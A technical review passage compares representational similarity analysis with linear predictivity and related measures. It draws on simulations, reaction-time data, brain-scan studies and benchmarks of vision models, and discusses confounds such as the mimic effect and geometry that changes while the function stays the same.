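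They generated the responses in three ways. In the linear condition, the response was half the sum of ten of the features. In the other two conditions, they computed correlation distances between the stimuli from all 20 features and positioned the stimuli along a line to preserve those distances as well as possible. The response was proportional to a stimulus's position on the line in one condition and a sigmoid function of that position in the other.

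| How the features determine the response | Regression | RSA, correlation distance, Pearson | RSA, correlation distance, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 94.2% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| Position based on distances, linear | 97.1% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Position based on distances, sigmoid | 95.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

When the response was a weighted sum of features, regression clearly beat Spearman RSA. Its lead over Pearson RSA was not significant (p = 0.77), but that p-value is corrected for many comparisons. The accuracies alone imply that the uncorrected p-value was at most about 0.04, so regression may well have a small advantage here.

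Noise probably explains why ranking the distances hurt. Only about 22% of the response's variance came from the features, so a small difference between two responses was mostly noise. Most differences were small, and ranking spreads them out, which gives them more influence than their size would.

With the sigmoid, both versions of RSA on correlation distances significantly beat regression. RSA on Euclidean distances did not, and its Pearson version was right only 83.4% of the time. Ranking does not explain the advantage of RSA on correlation distances, since Spearman's coefficient was right only three more times in 1,000 than Pearson's. Ranking the distances can't reverse the sigmoid, because the sigmoid acts on the responses and not on the distances between them.

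The nonlinearity isn't the main reason for RSA's success either. In harder conditions, Pearson RSA on correlation distances also beat regression with the linear version of the same response. With 100 stimuli, RSA was right 95.6% of the time and regression 87.3%. With twice the noise, the figures were 91.2% and 78.0%. Gao and colleagues had generated these responses from correlation distances, which gave RSA on correlation distances an advantage. RSA also had no weights to estimate, while regression had to estimate 20 from noisy data. The simulation shows that RSA does well when its distance measure matches the process that generated the data, but researchers seldom know that process.

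### How irrelevant features affect the two methods

In the weighted-sum condition, Gao and colleagues then changed only the features that had no effect on the response. Adding 40 independent irrelevant features to both sets lowered regression's accuracy from 94.2% to 90.0%, as expected with more weights to estimate, but raised the accuracy of Pearson RSA on correlation distances from 91.6% to 98.5%.

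This odd result probably occurs because correlation distance subtracts each row's average over all the features. The response was half the sum of ten features, so it depends partly on that average. With 20 features, half of the squared length of the direction that determines the response lies along the average, so subtracting it removes much of the signal. With 60 features, only a sixth of the squared length lies along the average.

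Correlations among irrelevant features had the opposite effect. Raising them from 0.2 to 0.8 left regression almost unchanged, at 93.8%, but reduced the same version of RSA to 76.1%. Features that rise and fall together can dominate the distances between stimuli, and RSA has no weights to reduce their influence.

Preprocessing matters for the same reason. Rotating the features onto their principal components, the directions along which they vary most, did not affect regression or Euclidean RSA. It improved RSA on correlation distances when the response was a weighted sum and made it worse in the other two conditions. Whitening, which also gives every component the same variance, lowered RSA's accuracy in all three conditions, and Euclidean RSA fell close to chance when the response was linear in the position based on distances. Whitening did not affect regression, which can rescale the components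 itself.

### Better fits and better choices

Gao and colleagues also simulated responses with many dimensions, which is closer to comparing two networks. They simulated 121 voxels measured in three runs, with a rival feature set that replaced only one of the ten relevant features. With 200 stimuli and strong noise, regression identified the correct feature set 92.3% of the time and Pearson RSA on correlation distances 91.4%. When neighbouring voxels shared noise, the figures fell to 86.5% and 88.2%. Pattern component modelling, which fits the covariance between stimuli that each feature set predicts, reached 98.4% using an estimate of the noise shared between voxels. How a method handled the noise therefore mattered more than whether it used distances or prediction.

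A hybrid method first uses ridge regression to predict every voxel from the features and then applies RSA to the predictions for new stimuli. With weak noise, this raised the average RSA score of the true feature set from 0.37 to 0.62 and that of the rival set from 0.33 to 0.59, so the gap between them hardly changed. With strong noise, where choosing between them was harder, the hybrid chose the true set 72.2% of the time, compared with 75.0% for RSA without fitted weights. A more flexible method can improve every model's score without making it easier to tell which model is right.

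Gao and colleagues also tested how well the methods compare the strength of a relation across two separate datasets, one generated with weights of 0.5 and the other with weights of 0.4. Regression gave the higher score to the dataset with the stronger relation 80.7% of the time, compared with 67.3% for Pearson RSA on correlation distances. The two methods had been only 2.6 percentage points apart when choosing between feature sets.

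### Reaction times for 4,026 words

Gao and colleagues also tested the methods on real data about how long people take to decide whether a string of letters is a word. One set of predictors contained nine measures of a word's frequency, and the other contained nine ratings of its emotional qualities, such as how pleasant it is. Earlier research had shown that frequency predicts these times well.

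On the full set of 4,026 words, frequency scored higher than emotion with every method. Regression gave an adjusted R² of 0.42 for frequency and 0.04 for emotion. Pearson RSA gave 0.32 and 0.02 with Euclidean distances, but only 0.07 and 0.03 with correlation distances. In random samples of 50 words, frequency scored higher than emotion 99.0% of the time with regression, 98.2% with Euclidean-distance RSA and 72.8% with correlation-distance RSA.

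Correlation distance suits these data badly. The nine frequency measures largely agree, so a common word is high on all of them and a rare word is low. Correlation distance subtracts each word's average, which removes most of that difference. Rotating the features onto their principal components raised the figure from 72.8% to 99.0%, which shows how much RSA on correlation distances can depend on the choice of axes. Nobody knows the true process behind reaction times, so these percentages measure how consistently each method made the expected choice.

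### When ranking the distances hardly matters

The choice between Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients may matter less in brain data than it did in the simulations. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, analysed scans of eight people viewing thousands of natural scenes. They divided each hemisphere into 180 regions and compared every region's distance table with those of the other participants and of vision and language models. They used correlation distances and Pearson's coefficient, and tested each score against 10,000 shuffles of the images.

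Vision models matched two routes through the visual brain, one that responds to scene layout and one that responds to people and animals. Language models mainly matched the second. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla report that they got consistent results when they repeated the main analyses with Spearman's coefficient, and again with CKA.

The distribution of the distances probably explains this. Correlation distances between patterns with many voxels can't exceed 2, and they tend to cluster around a typical value without extreme outliers, so their ranks carry almost the same information as their magnitudes. In the simulations with one response per stimulus, however, the differences between responses were skewed, with many small values and a few large ones, and the choice of coefficient made a difference of six percentage points. Computing both coefficients takes little extra work, and a large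 gap between them would suggest that a few unusually large distances dominate the Pearson score.

### Inputs that make different systems look alike

Dujmović and colleagues argue that a high RSA score does not show that two systems respond to the same properties of their inputs. If two properties vary together in the chosen inputs, a system that responds to one can have nearly the same distances between its representations as a system that responds to the other. They call this the mimic effect.

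Dujmović and colleagues show that the correlation between two systems' similarity tables can depend on the choice of inputs, which they call the modulation effect. They demonstrate it with two invented systems whose formulas they know. In one, the similarity of two inputs depends on the Euclidean distance between them, and in the other it depends on the angle between them. Angle and distance agreed for a set of birds and bicycles, so the two similarity tables were highly correlated. Angle and distance disagreed for a set of dogs and aeroplanes, so the correlation between the same two systems was low.

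The RSA score between the same two systems can change greatly with the choice of inputs. Suppose one system stores two features of each input as they are, and another divides them by the length of the vector they form, which keeps only their proportions. If all the inputs have a length of 1, the two representations are identical and the score is 1. For the inputs (1, 0), (4, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 4), the score from Euclidean distances is 0.30 using Pearson's coefficient and 0.43 using Spearman's, so ranking the distances does not solve the problem.

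Dujmović and colleagues report the same effects in recordings from human and monkey brains, and argue that such effects are likely in practice because common image sets have a hierarchy of categories. Two systems that separate animals from objects will have similar distance tables even if one uses shape and the other uses texture. They add that standard remedies, such as cross-validation, may not be enough, because the confounding property is often unknown.

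The criticism applies most directly to claims about mechanism. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers use "similar representations" only as shorthand for similar geometry, and a confound does not make that narrower claim false. Linear predictivity is also vulnerable to confounds. If one network encodes an object's size, another encodes its weight, and size and weight have a correlation of 0.9 in the evaluation inputs, regressing one network's representation on the other's gives an R² of 0.81.

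Researchers can check for a confound by changing the inputs and seeing whether the score changes. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found that agreement between participants in the route for people and animals fell sharply for scenes that contained neither. Statistically removing a single component, which mostly separated scenes with living beings from those without, reduced agreement in that route by 30%, compared with 8% in early visual areas. When they repeated the analysis on two other sets of brain scans, the two routes reappeared with a varied set of scenes but not with pictures of isolated objects. They conclude that their results depend on the stimuli and the task, and describe how the brain organises scenes, not the mechanisms behind that organisation.

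### Same function, different geometry

Even without confounds in the inputs, networks with different weights can compute the same function but have different representational geometries. Braun and colleagues worked this out exactly for linear networks with one hidden layer. As in the readout argument, an invertible matrix Q can change the hidden layer from H to HQ without affecting the output, provided the next weights undo the change. Braun and colleagues measure the similarity of two inputs by the dot product of their rows in H, which gives the table HHᵀ. After the change, the table is HQQᵀHᵀ, which is guaranteed to equal HHᵀ only if Q is a rotation or reflection. If Q multiplies one hidden dimension by ten, RSA can show a difference between two networks that compute the same function. This change doesn't affect linear predictivity, because regression can undo Q.

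Both methods can also give a perfect score to networks that compute different functions. Suppose two networks have identical hidden layers, but one outputs the sum of its two hidden values and the other outputs their difference. R² and RSA both equal 1 because the networks differ only in their output weights, which neither method compares.

Braun and colleagues trained a network to place items in a hierarchy, then chose other weights that computed the same function but arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant. When they let the weights drift at random among solutions that leave the hidden representations this flexible, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks being compared had the same function. R² in these experiments depended mainly on how much irrelevant input the hidden layers carried.

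RSA is more informative when a constraint limits this freedom. If a network minimises the total squared size of its weights, or of its hidden activations and output weights, the training data fully determine the similarity table. RSA scores between such networks then stay constant as the weights drift. But the two kinds of minimisation produce different tables, so RSA scores between a network of one kind and a network of the other are imperfect even when both compute the same function.

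Whether real networks have such solutions depends on how the networks were trained. Braun and colleagues prove that adding random noise to the weights favours networks with small hidden activations and output weights. They also prove that noise in the inputs and good performance on new data are not enough to determine the similarity table. Training often favours small weights too, which may be why separately trained networks agree as well as they do, but Braun and colleagues call this an inductive bias and not a general principle.

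The problem also occurs in nonlinear networks. A ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons was trained to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The adjustment didn't change the digit it predicted for any training image.

### Which measures tell networks apart?

Since theory alone does not pick a winner, researchers have also tested which measures recover known differences. Wu and colleagues compared 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet, from families with different architectures and training methods. They measured how well each similarity measure separates the families with

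d′ = (μ_within − μ_between) / √( (σ²_within + σ²_between)/2 )

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the similarities within a family or between two families.

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) used behaviour as the standard instead. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of 19 vision models and compared the classifiers' predictions and errors on 20 image datasets. They then correlated the similarity of the models' behaviour with the similarity of their representations. The table gives both sets of results. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection that best fits one representation to another.

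| Measure | Separation of model families (d′), Wu and colleagues | Correlation with behaviour, Bo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.53 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 | 0.66 |
| Procrustes alignment | 2.96 | 0.70 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 | 0.30 |
| CCA (different versions) | 1.02 and 1.55 | 0.22 |

Measures that preserve distances did better than linear predictivity in both studies. Among the measures that fit a map in Wu and colleagues' study, separation fell as the map became more flexible. Soft matching, which pairs individual units, had a d′ of 3.59, higher than Procrustes alignment and linear predictivity. Wu and colleagues also combined all the measures into one network of similarities, which raised d′ to 12.42. Part of that gain probably comes from the combination method, which strengthens links between models with similar neighbours and so tightens any clusters.

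Wu and colleagues found the same general pattern when they tried to tell ten visual regions apart across four people's brains. This seems to contradict Thobani and colleagues, who found that regression identified brain areas better than soft matching did. The fitting method may account for some of the disagreement. Thobani and colleagues used ridge regression, while Wu and colleagues used least squares without a penalty on only 1,000 images. Wu and colleagues excluded CCA from the brain comparison because the regions had so many voxels relative to images that CCA's scores were inflated. Having so few images would also make unpenalised regression predict new responses poorly, so its weak result may be little evidence of how well linear predictivity would work with a suitable penalty.

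This explanation doesn't apply to the results of Bo and colleagues, who used ridge regression, scored it on new images and averaged the scores for the two directions of prediction. Linear predictivity still barely separated trained networks from untrained ones, with a d′ of 0.55, compared with 3.73 for Procrustes alignment. Bo and colleagues note that trained networks can predict the activations of untrained ones well, because a flexible map can turn a complex representation into a simpler one.

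The two studies disagree about what a good measure should detect. Separating model families is useful only if the families differ in a way that matters. Bo and colleagues found that behaviour clearly separated trained from untrained models but hardly separated architectures, for which the best behavioural measure had a d′ of 0.61. Soft matching separated architectures better than the other representational measures, with a d′ of 1.61, so some of the differences it detects may have little effect on the models' behaviour. Soft matching may still suit a researcher who wants to know how a network works inside.

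The behavioural results also have limits. The 19 models included untrained versions of four architectures, so part of the correlation with behaviour may reflect the easy contrast between trained and untrained networks. The RSA scores in the two studies aren't fully comparable, because Bo and colleagues compared the distance tables using Kendall's coefficient and Wu and colleagues used Pearson's. Bo and colleagues also point out that they defined behaviour through a linear classifier that uses all the units. If a brain bases its decisions on a few neurons, measures that compare individual units could match behaviour better.
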